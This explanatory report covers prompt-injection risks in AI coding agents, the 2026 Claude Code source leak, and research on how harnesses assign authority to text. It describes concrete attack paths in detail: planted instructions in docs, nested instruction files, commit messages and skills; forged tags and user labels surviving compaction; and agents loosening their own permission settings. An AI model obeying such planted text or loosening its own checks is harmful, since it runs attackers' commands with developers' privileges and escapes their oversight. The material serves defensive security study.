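# Security risks from exposing the internals of AI coding agents

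## What are the internals of a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model plus software that lets it read a software project, edit the files and run commands on a computer. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, and Cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion to about 2020, chat assistants to 2022 and agents to 2024. A chat assistant returns text that a programmer must then apply by hand, as Anthropic notes. An agent changes the project directly, so a mistake or a manipulation takes effect without a programmer applying it.

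A coding agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixed before the developer installed the product. It produces text in response to text and cannot open a file by itself. The harness builds the model's input and carries out or blocks the actions requested in the model's output. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the harness. OpenAI publishes the harness of its Codex command-line tool as open source, and the leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 exposed the harness, not the weights. "Internals" therefore means the harness's code and rules, and the instructions the vendor ships inside it.

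### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an agent and types "fix this failing test". (A test is a small program that checks whether another piece of code behaves as intended.)

By then the harness has already begun assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. In Claude Code the system prompt comes first. It contains the vendor's standing instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting, and the user never sees it. It takes up 4,200 tokens in the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. A token is the word or word fragment in which models process text. The harness adds the state of the project's version history to the end of the system prompt, including recent commits, which are saved changes with a short message attached. Anthropic lists what else loads before the developer types: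 instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, notes saved from earlier sessions, the names of connected tools, and descriptions of skills, which are short files of guidance for particular kinds of task.

Codex follows a similar routine, which the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness inserts a message describing the limits on shell commands and when to ask for permission. It can add a second message from the user's configuration file. It then adds instructions gathered from several sources and a note of the current folder and the type of shell. Finally, it appends the four words the developer typed.

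OpenAI's server turns the whole list into one prompt and runs the model on it. The output is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names an action and gives its details. Here the first tool call would probably be to run the test suite.

At this point the tool call is still only text, and nothing has run on the machine. The harness checks the call against the permission rules. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the test command and lets them approve it once, approve it for future sessions too, switch to automatic review, or refuse. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode instead, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. If the command passes, the harness runs it, possibly inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits access to files and network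 connections.

The harness then appends the test output to the context and runs the model again. Further rounds follow in which the agent searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits one and reruns the tests. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the loop as two lines, given here without the fixed list of available tools:

Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ, E)

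C is the context at round i, M the model, T the tool calls it produces, and E the environment in which the harness executes them. The second line is the one that matters for security, because it adds whatever a file or command returns to the context, and the next tool call depends on that context. Bolin explains that Codex resends the conversation at every round, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence from the first file is still part of the input when the agent edits the last one, unless the harness has shortened the session in between.

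### Which internals matter to an attacker

Someone who wants to steer this loop from outside would want to know its system prompt, loading rules, message roles, compaction rules, permission rules and sandbox limits.

The system prompt contains the conventions the vendor wants the model to follow, including how to use tools and, in some products, when to ask for approval. Users typically cannot modify it, though Li and colleagues note that some agents allow customisation. An attacker who reads it learns what kind of instruction that model treats as ordinary and acceptable.

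Loading rules determine which files enter the context automatically. Anthropic documents Claude Code's rules in detail. At launch, the harness loads every CLAUDE.md in the current folder and the folders above it. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the agent reads or edits another file there. An instruction file can import further files, up to four hops deep. The first time a project's file imports something from outside the working folder, the developer gets an approval dialog, which Anthropic added to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. The harness loads a skill's description at the start and its body only when the agent uses the skill. An attacker who knows these rules can tell which files the harness will load automatically and which will go unread unless the task leads the agent to them.

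Each piece of text also has a message role, which indicates how much authority the model should give it. OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant, and Li and colleagues add tool output below these. A file's name can suggest a different level of authority from its role. For example, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes its content as "context, not enforced configuration".

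When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the session. The contents of the CLAUDE.md file at the project's root survive because the harness reads the file from disk again. According to Anthropic, the harness also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing those changed most recently. Developers can use this information to decide where to keep important rules, but attackers can use it to identify where planted text lasts longest.

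The other two internals limit actions. Lecturers at UT Austin summarize them as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Claude Code's permission rules mostly govern when it must ask. The harness checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Text in the context can change which command the model requests, but it cannot by itself change what the rules permit.

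A sandbox limits even an approved command that does more than its name suggests, because the operating system restricts the running process. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that, by default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder and needs approval for each new internet domain, but can read almost the entire computer, including common locations for cloud and server credentials, unless the user blocks them. Anthropic also states that this sandbox does not cover everything in a session. Similarly, Bolin says that Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool but not to tools from outside servers, which must provide their own protection.

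### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection means planting instructions that divert a model from its task. In direct prompt injection, someone enters the instructions through the main input channel, as when a user tries to persuade a chatbot to break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, a comment in source code, or an issue (a bug report or request posted on a project's page). The indirect form is the greater worry with coding agents because the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker.

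The failing test might involve a library written by strangers, whose documentation tells anyone debugging it to carry out some unrelated step first. The agent has good reason to open the documentation, and the harness appends the whole file, including that instruction. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that such text need not contain malware. Neutral wording is enough, since the model may treat the instruction as a legitimate requirement of the project.

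The model can't simply ignore an instruction in a low-authority message, because it has no separate channel for commands. Databases largely solved a comparable problem by letting programmers send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A coding agent's harness keeps messages apart as labelled items in a list, but the list and its labels become a single sequence of tokens before the model runs. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The model computes its next output from the whole sequence, so a sentence under a low-authority label can still shape the next tool call.

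Liu and colleagues conclude, correctly, that there is no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Labels still have some effect, because vendors have trained their models to favour instructions in higher roles. Maloyan and Namiot cite Anthropic's own benchmark, in which 88% of injections against Claude 3.7 were blocked. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, and newer models may well do better. But a learned tendency that sometimes fails is much weaker than a rule that software enforces, particularly when the attacker can keep trying.

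Even with better labels, the model would still have to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write one that appears to. A coding agent is useful partly because it takes guidance from what it reads. An error message about a missing setting and a note in the documentation about building the project before testing it are both data, and both should change what the agent does next. A model that disregarded every instruction in project files would resist this attack but would also fail at many ordinary repairs.

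A successful injection can do more harm in a coding agent than in a chatbot. Liu and colleagues observe that in a chatbot it produces bad text, which the user can still reject. A coding agent can instead produce a command that runs with the developer's privileges.

### Connected systems and stolen data

Many agents connect to systems beyond the developer's machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside data and services, and an MCP server is the program that provides that access. Anthropic says Claude Code can use MCP servers to read design documents in Google Drive or update tickets in a project tracker. Agents also open and review pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers inspect before accepting. Some teams run agents to review code or sort incoming issues inside a CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests,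 builds and releases software when a project changes.

These connections often depend on access tokens, strings of characters that prove to a service that the holder has certain rights. They are unrelated to the tokens in which models process text. One access token can grant broad access. Maloyan and Namiot describe an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that holds a token for a set of repositories (stored projects with their histories) and does not ask for confirmation before reading each file.

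*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An agent fixing a failing test can meet all three conditions in an ordinary setup. The private data are the source code and any credentials the agent can read. The library documentation it reads is untrusted content. It can send data out through a network command or a comment on a public pull request.

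Theft by this route fails if any one condition is missing, so the list can be used to test a given setup. It also shows why one kind of isolation may not be enough. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network, because without the network limit a hijacked agent could send out secret keys, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Willison's conditions cover only theft. An agent with no outward connection can still write a hidden flaw into the code it is repairing. Besides theft, Maloyan and Namiot list inserting malicious code, gaining privileges, disrupting work and establishing lasting access as attackers' goals.

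### Knowledge and a place to write

Attackers can pursue any of these goals without breaking into the developer's computer, but they need somewhere to put text. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the victim's machine but either controls content that the agent will fetch, such as a web page or a pull request, or publishes a component that the victim will use, such as a skill or an MCP server. The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme can only post public issues, pull requests, code comments, documentation and web pages, and cannot alter the system prompt or intercept what the user types.

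An injection attack requires a way to write to something the agent reads, and knowing the agent's internals does not provide one. Someone who can post an issue on a project where an agent reads issues may be able to inject instructions without having studied the harness. That person could still learn from the harness's code which file loads automatically, what role its text will carry and whether it will remain after compaction.

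## How did the internals become public?

On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on X that anyone could download the source code of Claude Code. The code he had found was the harness, including its permission checks and system prompts. Within hours, others had copied it to GitHub. Outsiders already knew parts of the design from the installed program, Anthropic's documentation and an earlier leak, but they did not have the current harness in readable form.

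### The leak of 31 March 2026

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8 MB debugging file called a source map. Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, had posted his discovery of the file, with a download link, by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained*. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, a difference that time zones may explain.

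Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with extra error checking. Before a release, a program called a bundler turns their files into plain JavaScript, merges them, removes the comments and shortens the names. A function named "checkDenyRules" might become "q7". This minified code runs as before, but a reader must work out each part's purpose from its behaviour.

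Minification also makes errors hard to trace, because an error report gives a position in the merged file. A source map solves this by matching positions in the minified code to lines and names in the original. It can also contain the full text of the original files, or an address to fetch them from. Anyone who has that text can read the original code, including its comments.

Accounts differ on whether the Claude Code source map contained the source code or pointed to it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describe a map that pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes the code as embedded in the map. Either way, readers obtained about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in roughly 1,900 files.

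The source map file got into the package because Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, which generates source maps by default. A publisher can keep such files out of an npm package by listing which files to exclude or which to include, but the security company Zscaler reports that neither list kept this one out.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. If so, the normal safeguards did not stop the file from being released. The company withdrew the version from npm and promised to take measures to prevent another leak, though InfoQ noted in April that Anthropic had not yet published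 details.

The leak did not include the model's weights. Anthropic said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, which anyone with a copy of the code could check. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, says the training data also stayed private. She calls the leaked material "an operational blueprint" of how the current version is designed to work.

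The exposed code included most of the internals that matter to an attacker. InfoQ counts roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, and a component of about 46,000 lines that manages calls to the model. Zscaler lists the permission logic, the connections to MCP servers, the system prompts and the code that handles hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points in a session.

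### Copies and takedowns

Anthropic could withdraw the package but had little control over the copies. The Hacker News (2026) found one public repository still online in early April, with more than 84,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 82,000 forks. A fork is a copy under another user's account that GitHub keeps linked to the original repository.

Late on the day of the leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that copyright owners use to have copies removed from websites. The notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* explains that many of these contained no leaked code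 and were forks of the official Claude Code repository, which Anthropic keeps public so that people can report bugs and suggest fixes.

Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. GitHub had removed more than 8,100 repositories, a figure that some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, give as the number of takedown requests.

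Removing every copy would still have left the design in circulation. The developer Sigrid Jin, with help from OpenAI's Codex, quickly produced Claw-Code, a Python rewrite of the harness's core architecture. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files, and heise online reports that it remained available after the takedowns. A faithful description of how the harness works may be as useful as the original text to someone planning an injection.

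### Malware under the leak's name

Criminals exploited the demand for copies almost immediately. Zscaler's researchers found a GitHub repository advertised as a working version of the leaked source, with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The download contained a program that installed two pieces of malware. Vidar steals information such as saved passwords and login sessions, and GhostSocks routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. The link appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code" before it was removed, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026).

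This attack did happen, but it did not depend on the design of Claude Code. TrendAI traces it to a campaign that had been running since February 2026 and had impersonated more than 25 software brands, including trading bots, video generators and an iPhone unlocking tool. The operators switched to the Claude Code name within 24 hours of the leak and kept delivering the same malware. TrendAI says they "did not need the source code itself". The victims were people looking for the leaked code, and the fraud would have worked just as well if the real files had been unreadable.

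The campaign seems to have accounted for a small share of the copies. TrendAI scanned 104 repositories created under related keywords within seven days of the leak and confirmed that two distributed malware. Zscaler also warned of attackers planting backdoors in forks of the real code. Both companies sell protection against such threats, and TrendAI used its report to introduce a product, but they separately identified the same malware and method.

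A second alarm seems to have been false. The leaked code referred to internal packages that did not exist on the public npm registry, and an account called "pacifier136" registered five of those names. Anyone who tried to build the leaked program might then have downloaded a stranger's package instead of Anthropic's, an attack known as dependency confusion. The packages were empty, but the researcher Clément Dumas warned that a malicious update could follow. The Hacker News later added that Anthropic itself appeared to have reserved the names to prevent such an attack.

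News reports also linked the leak to an attack on axios, a library for network requests. Attackers published versions containing a remote-access program between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March, and anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm in that window may have received one. InfoQ describes the two events as unrelated. The timing supports this, since the window closed almost five hours before the time Hindustan Times gives for Shou's post.

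### Earlier leaks

Anthropic had exposed Claude Code's source before. Nolan reports that an early version revealed its original code in February 2025, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and that Anthropic then removed the software and the public code. Axios also calls the 2026 leak the second "in just over a year".

Takedown notices from the following month show that copies had spread. On 10 March 2025 Anthropic asked for the removal of a repository called "claude-code" and its forks, and GitHub (2025) applied the request to a network of 438 repositories. Anthropic did not explain in that notice how the code had become public. In a second notice, which GitHub applied to 15 repositories, Anthropic quoted a project's author, who claimed to have built it from "TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package".

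The mention of TypeScript suggests that the code did not come from a normal package, which contains only minified JavaScript. This is consistent with InfoQ's report that versions from 2025 also shipped with full source maps. Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility that the code came from its public repository instead, which the company said had at first contained more files than it later showed.

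InfoQ calls the 2026 leak "reportedly the third instance" of this kind of error but doesn't identify the other two. There is good evidence for at least one earlier leak, but InfoQ's "reportedly" is the only support for a count of three. Some reports also count a different accident, which did not involve Claude Code's source. Days before the 2026 leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 internal files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

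### What outsiders could read without a leak

A harness that runs on a customer's computer is difficult to keep secret. Every copy of Claude Code already contained the minified program, and InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that the prompts were readable in it as plain text. Patient readers could also recover much of the logic, and Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered the tool before 2026.

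The leak made Claude Code's internals easier to study and findings about them more certain. Before the leak, Southbridge published an analysis of Claude Code that Claude Opus 4 had generated with help from other models. The company warned that it could not guarantee that any of the examples were in the real code. On the day of the leak, alex000kim (2026) could cite the file and line numbers of one mechanism and the named switch that controlled another. The leaked code also included comments explaining the programmers' reasons, which minified code lacks. One comment records an assumption about how many parts a legitimate command would have. That assumption led to a flaw in the deny rules, which the security firm Adversa AI reported within days.

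Other vendors publish this material deliberately. The harness of Codex CLI is open source, and Willison (2025) quoted its main prompt in *openai/codex* when OpenAI released it. Google's Gemini CLI and Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, are also open source. Anyone can read these harnesses with names and comments intact and follow each change between versions. The 2026 leak therefore let attackers study Claude Code as they could already study several competitors. They learned little from it about those competitors, whose rules for loading files and granting permissions can differ from Claude Code's.

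Vendors' documentation reveals a good deal even when the code is closed. Anthropic's, for example, covers loading rules and compaction. But documentation describes intended behaviour and omits most thresholds and unusual cases. Readable source code provides missing details, such as the separate stages of compaction, and lets readers check whether the program behaves as documented.

Workflow files, which contain the instructions for a CI/CD pipeline, are another source. Projects usually keep these files alongside their code, so anyone can read them if the project is public. They may show which events start an agent, what task it receives and which tools it may use. A leak of the harness could not reveal these details, because each project sets up its own pipeline. An attacker with both the workflow file and the harness's source code can learn how a target has configured its agent and what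 the harness does with each setting.

Users can also extract a system prompt from a running agent. They can persuade the model to repeat its instructions, although it may omit or invent parts of them. Recording the requests that the harness sends from the user's machine is more reliable. Anthropic evidently expected competitors to record this traffic. According to alex000kim, the leaked code contains a feature that signals the server to add decoy tool definitions to the system prompt, so that anyone using recorded sessions to train a rival model would train it on false data.

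A recorded prompt shows exactly what the harness sent, but only in that session. The source code contains all the pieces the harness uses to build prompts and the conditions for including each one. A reader can therefore find a message that appears only after a rare error, or only in one permission mode, without triggering it.

Readable source code can also mislead, because some of it does not run. Zscaler counts 44 feature flags in the leaked code, which are switches that turn features on or off without removing them. More than 20 of the flags were for features Anthropic had not released. One of these, KAIROS, would let Claude Code keep working in the background while its user is away. An attacker who planned around KAIROS would have been targeting a feature customers did not yet have. The leaked files also come from a single version, and Anthropic can change any rule in them with the next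 update.

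## How does an agent choose which text to obey?

Models have learned to favour instructions in higher message roles, but the harness assigns each piece of text its role. It also controls where to look for text and how long to keep it. Li and colleagues studied how 12 harnesses do this, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenClaw. They analysed the leaked version of Claude Code, 2.1.88, and their ethics statement confirms that they took its code from the source map in the npm package. They used the code only as a test subject, limited access to their own team and did not publish it.

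### Content, role and scope

A context source is anything from which the harness takes text for the model, such as an instruction file, a tool result or the output of a version-control command. Li and colleagues describe each source by three properties:

Sₖ = (sₖ, ρₖ, σₖ)

Here sₖ is the text, ρₖ is the message role in which it enters the context, and σₖ is its scope. Session-scoped text lasts only until the session ends. Project-scoped text applies to every session on that project, and user-scoped text applies to all of the developer's projects.

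Roles are also ranked, though vendors define the ranking differently. OpenAI ranks five roles, while Anthropic's interface has only user and assistant messages, with separate fields for the system prompt and for tool results. Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes a ranking as explicit as OpenAI's, so the researchers derived one from the companies' documentation and research.

Harnesses also give comparable files different roles. Codex and Claude Code added project instruction files such as AGENTS.md to the context as user messages, while Cline, Kimi CLI and OpenClaw gave them the system role. The same sentence in such a file can therefore have more authority in Cline than in Codex.

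Now suppose that an attacker controls the text in source j and that this text ends up in source k. Context privilege escalation by role occurs when

ρⱼ < ρₖ and sⱼ ≃ sₖ

and escalation by scope occurs when

σⱼ < σₖ and sⱼ ≃ sₖ

The symbol ≃ means that the two texts are equal or similar. One movement can satisfy both conditions.

The definitions set no threshold for similarity, and the movement they describe is often harmless. A developer who asks an agent to copy a useful tip from a library's manual into CLAUDE.md causes the same change of role and scope. The movement is an attack when a stranger wrote the text and the developer did not want it there. A harness that stores only the text does not record who wrote it or whether the developer wanted it.

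### How a tool result becomes a project rule

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test opens the outside library's documentation, which enters the context as a tool result. One passage looks like a convention for projects that use the library and includes a request to record it in the project's instruction file. The agent makes the edit, which is an ordinary change to a file in the working folder. The developer later starts a new session for an unrelated task.

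| Moment | Where the text is | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the documentation | Tool result | Tool | Session |
| The agent edits the instruction file | File on disk | None until the harness loads it | Project |
| The next session starts | Instruction file in the context | User, or system in some harnesses | Project |

Both inequalities hold, since the tool role ranks below the user role and a session is narrower than a project. The attacker's text had to influence the model from the tool role only once, just enough to cause an edit to the instruction file. After that, the agent loads the text alongside the team's real conventions, with nothing to show where it came from. The text would remain even if the developer removed the library, and if the developer commits the instruction file, colleagues who use the same agent will load it too.

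A harness could break this chain by treating instruction files differently from other project files. It could ask the developer to approve every write to them, whatever the permission mode, and show which text prompted the change. Or it could keep the agent's notes in a separate file and load them in a low-authority role. Developers often want agents to update these files, though, and they would face more approval requests or get notes that carry less authority.

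### Sources that developers do not expect

Li and colleagues identify 16 features of context assembly that an attacker can use. Seven of them involve sources that a developer may not know the harness reads.

Nested instruction files are one such source. Gemini CLI searches down from its starting folder, through up to 200 folders, and loads every GEMINI.md it finds. In the researchers' demonstration, a cautious user checked the instruction file at the top of an unfamiliar project and those in the obvious subfolders. But the attacker's file was deep inside a folder that looked like build output, and Gemini CLI loaded it at launch.

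Skills can also enter the context unnoticed. Claude Code looks for skill folders near the files it touches, so if an archive from the internet contains a skill, the skill's description can enter the context as soon as the agent reads another file in the archive. Seven of the 12 harnesses put skill descriptions in the system role, although Claude Code does not.

Agents also give the model text from sources other than guidance files. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add a listing of the project's files to a user message, so a file's name can reach the model even if nobody opens the file. Claude Code's system prompt includes the first lines of the five most recent commit messages, so a contributor's commit message can enter the highest role once a maintainer checks out or merges the contributor's branch. This case stretches the researchers' definition of escalation because the text starts in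 the highest role instead of moving there from a weaker position in the context. The escalation is that this role gives the text more authority than its writer should have.

In one demonstration, a commit message of this kind led Claude Code to add a comment to source files while correcting their formatting. A second agent, Aider, was watching the same files for comments addressed to it. Aider acted on the comment and loosened Claude Code's permission settings.

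To use these sources, an attacker must know which names and folders the harness searches, when it searches them, and how deep. Vendors document some of this, but the researchers found that they typically leave out sources such as file listings and commit messages. Anyone with the source code can look up the undocumented details.

The direct fix is for the agent to automatically load guidance only from places the developer has approved, and to show the full list at launch. File listings and commit messages could enter as tool results when a task needs them. The agent would still see the attacker's words, but in the role with the least authority. Li and colleagues recommend that vendors publish a manifest of every context source with its role and scope, like the component lists that some companies supply with their software. Defenders would then know what to check. But a manifest doesn't fix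 any flaws by itself, and attackers could read it too.

### Markup that looks like a boundary

Almost all of the harnesses put XML-style opening and closing tags around pieces of context, such as a skill description or an instruction file, to show where each begins and ends. Unlike the special tokens that mark message roles, these tags are plain text, so someone who writes a skill description can include a closing tag in it. The words that follow then appear to be outside the description, as if the harness had written them.

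This requires the exact tag names, which anyone can find in the source code or a recorded prompt. To fix this, the harness should escape outside text before inserting it, as web programmers have long done. Escaping replaces the characters that form tags with harmless equivalents.

Escaping prevents forged tags, but a passage can still sound as if it came from someone else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put identical passages of web text inside different role tags and built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. When style and tag indicated different roles, style had more influence on the role the model assigned. A model can therefore classify text that reads like a user's request as user text, even when the harness has labelled it correctly.

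Tags in the model's output can also cause problems. Cline version 3.77.0 prompted the model to write tool calls as tagged text in its reply, and the harness then searched the reply for those tags. This let Cline work with many different models, but it also meant that the harness could run a tool call the model was only quoting.

In one demonstration, a maintainer used Cline to sort issues. He had disabled command execution and told the agent to print any injection it found instead of following it. The model recognised an injection in an issue and printed it. Cline then found tool-call tags in the printed text and carried out the calls, which created an instruction file and changed Cline's own settings so that it would approve commands automatically.

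A better model would not have helped, because the model made no error. The harness can avoid this fault by accepting tool calls only through a separate, structured field of the model's output and treating everything in the reply as text for the user.

### Rules about loading and overriding

The remaining seven vectors exploit a harness's rules for selecting, replacing, refreshing or acting on what it finds. For example, Codex ignores AGENTS.md if the same folder contains AGENTS.override.md. An outsider who adds an override file in a pull request can therefore replace the maintainers' rules without editing AGENTS.md. This matters most when Codex reviews pull requests automatically.

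Kimi CLI goes through an ordered list of skill folders and uses the first one that exists, so an empty folder near the top hides every skill below it. If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw keeps the one it finds later and Goose keeps the one it finds first. Neither order is safe, since an attacker who knows the rule can put a skill with the same name where the agent will choose it. A safer harness would report the conflict, let the user choose, and never let a file from a less trusted location replace one from a more trusted location.

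Some harnesses also let the agent change the rules it runs under. In the mode that runs actions without asking for approval, 10 of the 12 harnesses let the agent edit its own configuration, while Claude Code and Aider still asked. Configuration files can determine which sources the harness loads next time and which commands it permits. The agent does not need write access to these files during normal work, so a harness can withhold it.

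Gemini CLI's sandbox confined the agent to the project folder, but a built-in tool for saving memories ran outside the sandbox and could write to the user's global instruction file. In the demonstration with the nested GEMINI.md, the attacker's text got the agent to use this tool to save the attacker's instructions in the global file. They would then apply to every later project, even if the user deleted the suspicious one. Gemini CLI also reloaded its instruction files after each save, so the instructions took effect in the same session. The fix is to apply the sandbox's limits to built-in tools, or at least to ask the user before any write to global files.

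Even more dangerous, a Claude Code skill's author can embed commands in its text, and the harness runs them and inserts their output when the agent uses the skill. The researchers combined this feature with the discovery of skills in downloaded archives. A user asked the agent to imitate a website, and the agent downloaded the site's template. It then chose a relevant-looking skill from the template, and the embedded command ran the attacker's code. The permission check did not stop the command because the user had already approved the programs it called. Requiring the user to install a skill before the harness runs anything inside it would prevent this attack.

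### How common the faults were

To go beyond individual examples, Li and colleagues built CORA (Context Risk Analyzer). A language model first reads a harness's source code and lists candidate context sources with their roles and scopes. Because the model may list sources that don't exist, CORA then places a random string in each one, starts the real harness and inspects the request the harness sends to its own model. The string's position in the request shows the source's role. CORA determines the source's scope by launching the harness three times, twice in one project and once elsewhere.

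CORA then looks for pairs of sources where moving text from one to the other would raise its role, scope or both. For each pair, it automates the documentation example above. It puts an instruction in the lower source, runs the agent and checks whether the text has reached the higher source. It then deletes the original instruction, starts a second session with an unrelated task and checks whether the harness loads the copy and whether the agent obeys it.

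CORA found 463 candidate sources and confirmed 282 of them. Of the confirmed sources, 183 entered the context in the system role and 181 had project scope. They were made up of 97 configuration files; 79 skills, MCP servers and similar components; 68 instruction and memory files; and 38 items, such as file listings, that the harness generates or collects.

The paper calls all 282 sources vulnerable, a stronger claim than its test supports. The test uses a random string to show that text in a given place reaches the model with a given role and scope, but not that an outsider can write to that place. Many of the 282 sources are files on the developer's own disk.

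The tests of pairs are better evidence. The whole sequence, ending with the agent obeying the copied instruction, worked on 1,028 of 1,761 paths with GPT-5.4 mini and 1,034 with GPT-5.5, or 58% to 59%. The larger model was no safer overall, although results varied by harness. Codex was safer with GPT-5.5, while OpenClaw was less safe. On Claude Code, 40 of 51 paths worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Claude Opus 4.6. On Gemini CLI, 65 of 102 paths worked with each of the two Gemini 2.5 models tested.

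These rates could be too high or too low as a guide to real attacks. They could be too high because the copied instruction asked only for harmless actions, such as running a "hello world" script, and a model may be more likely to refuse a request to steal passwords. The test also began with the instruction already in the lower source, where a real attacker would first have to put it. The rates could be too low because CORA used a simple template, and a skilled attacker could write something more persuasive or combine several vectors. Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since the test.

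The inventory seems fairly complete. The researchers spent 40 hours listing the sources of two harnesses by hand. CORA found 28 of the 30 they listed in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false report.

The team says it carried out complete proof-of-concept attacks on all 12 harnesses, using models that included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper reports no victims. The researchers say that they informed all 12 vendors or maintainers, that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and that new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the threats. They do not specify which of the 16 vectors the new versions close.

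### Compaction and the lost author

Text can also gain authority within a single session, without anyone writing a file. During compaction, a model condenses messages with different roles into one new text, which needs its own role.

Writing for the security company Straiker on the day of the Claude Code leak, Zhou (2026) argued in *Claude Code Source Leak* that attackers could exploit this. According to Zhou's reading of the code, Claude Code reduces its context in four stages, beginning with limits on individual tool results and ending with a full summary. Files the agent has read are exempt from the first stage, and results from MCP servers are exempt from the second, so text from either source can survive until the full summary.

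Anthropic instructs the model writing that summary to preserve the user's messages and pay special attention to the user's feedback. Afterwards, the harness prompts the agent to continue without asking the user further questions. Zhou concluded that an instruction in a file could enter the summary as if the user had given it, and called this laundering. In the notation above, the text would move from the tool role to the user role, and its scope would remain one session.

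Zhou based the argument on reading the source code and reported no test. One detail that Zhou quotes even counts against it, since the summarising model is instructed to preserve user messages "that are not tool results". Anthropic had evidently thought about the distinction between tool results and other user messages. CLAUDE.md is still grouped with the user's own text, however, because it is supplied as a user message.

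Two later studies tested the idea. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined nine harnesses, not including Claude Code, and found that the result depended on how each one presents the conversation to the summarising model. Pi, OpenCode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands turn it into one long string, with a text label before each message to show who produced it. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue pass on a list of messages, with each message's role stored in a separate field.

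Dabirsiaghi planted a line in material the agent would read. The line began with the user's label and claimed that the user had already approved a certain command. In the five harnesses that use written labels, the summary recorded this approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of 15 runs each. In the other four harnesses, it never did. In a separate test with Pi, removing the forged label lowered the rate from 87% to 6%. This is the same fault as with the XML-style tags, and the harness can fix it the same way, by escaping the labels or keeping the roles in separate fields.

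A forged approval in the summary only sometimes led the agent to act. Dabirsiaghi ran Pi in a realistic session, where the agent at first inspected the attacker's setup script and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. In five matching sessions without the forged line, the agent ran nothing after compaction.

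The outcome depended largely on whether the summary kept the agent's earlier refusal. When the conversation contained a detailed, reasoned refusal, the agent ran the command in only 1 of 40 runs with forged text. The samples are small, and the script was harmless. The agent never ran a version that would have stolen credentials, even when the summary contained the forged approval.

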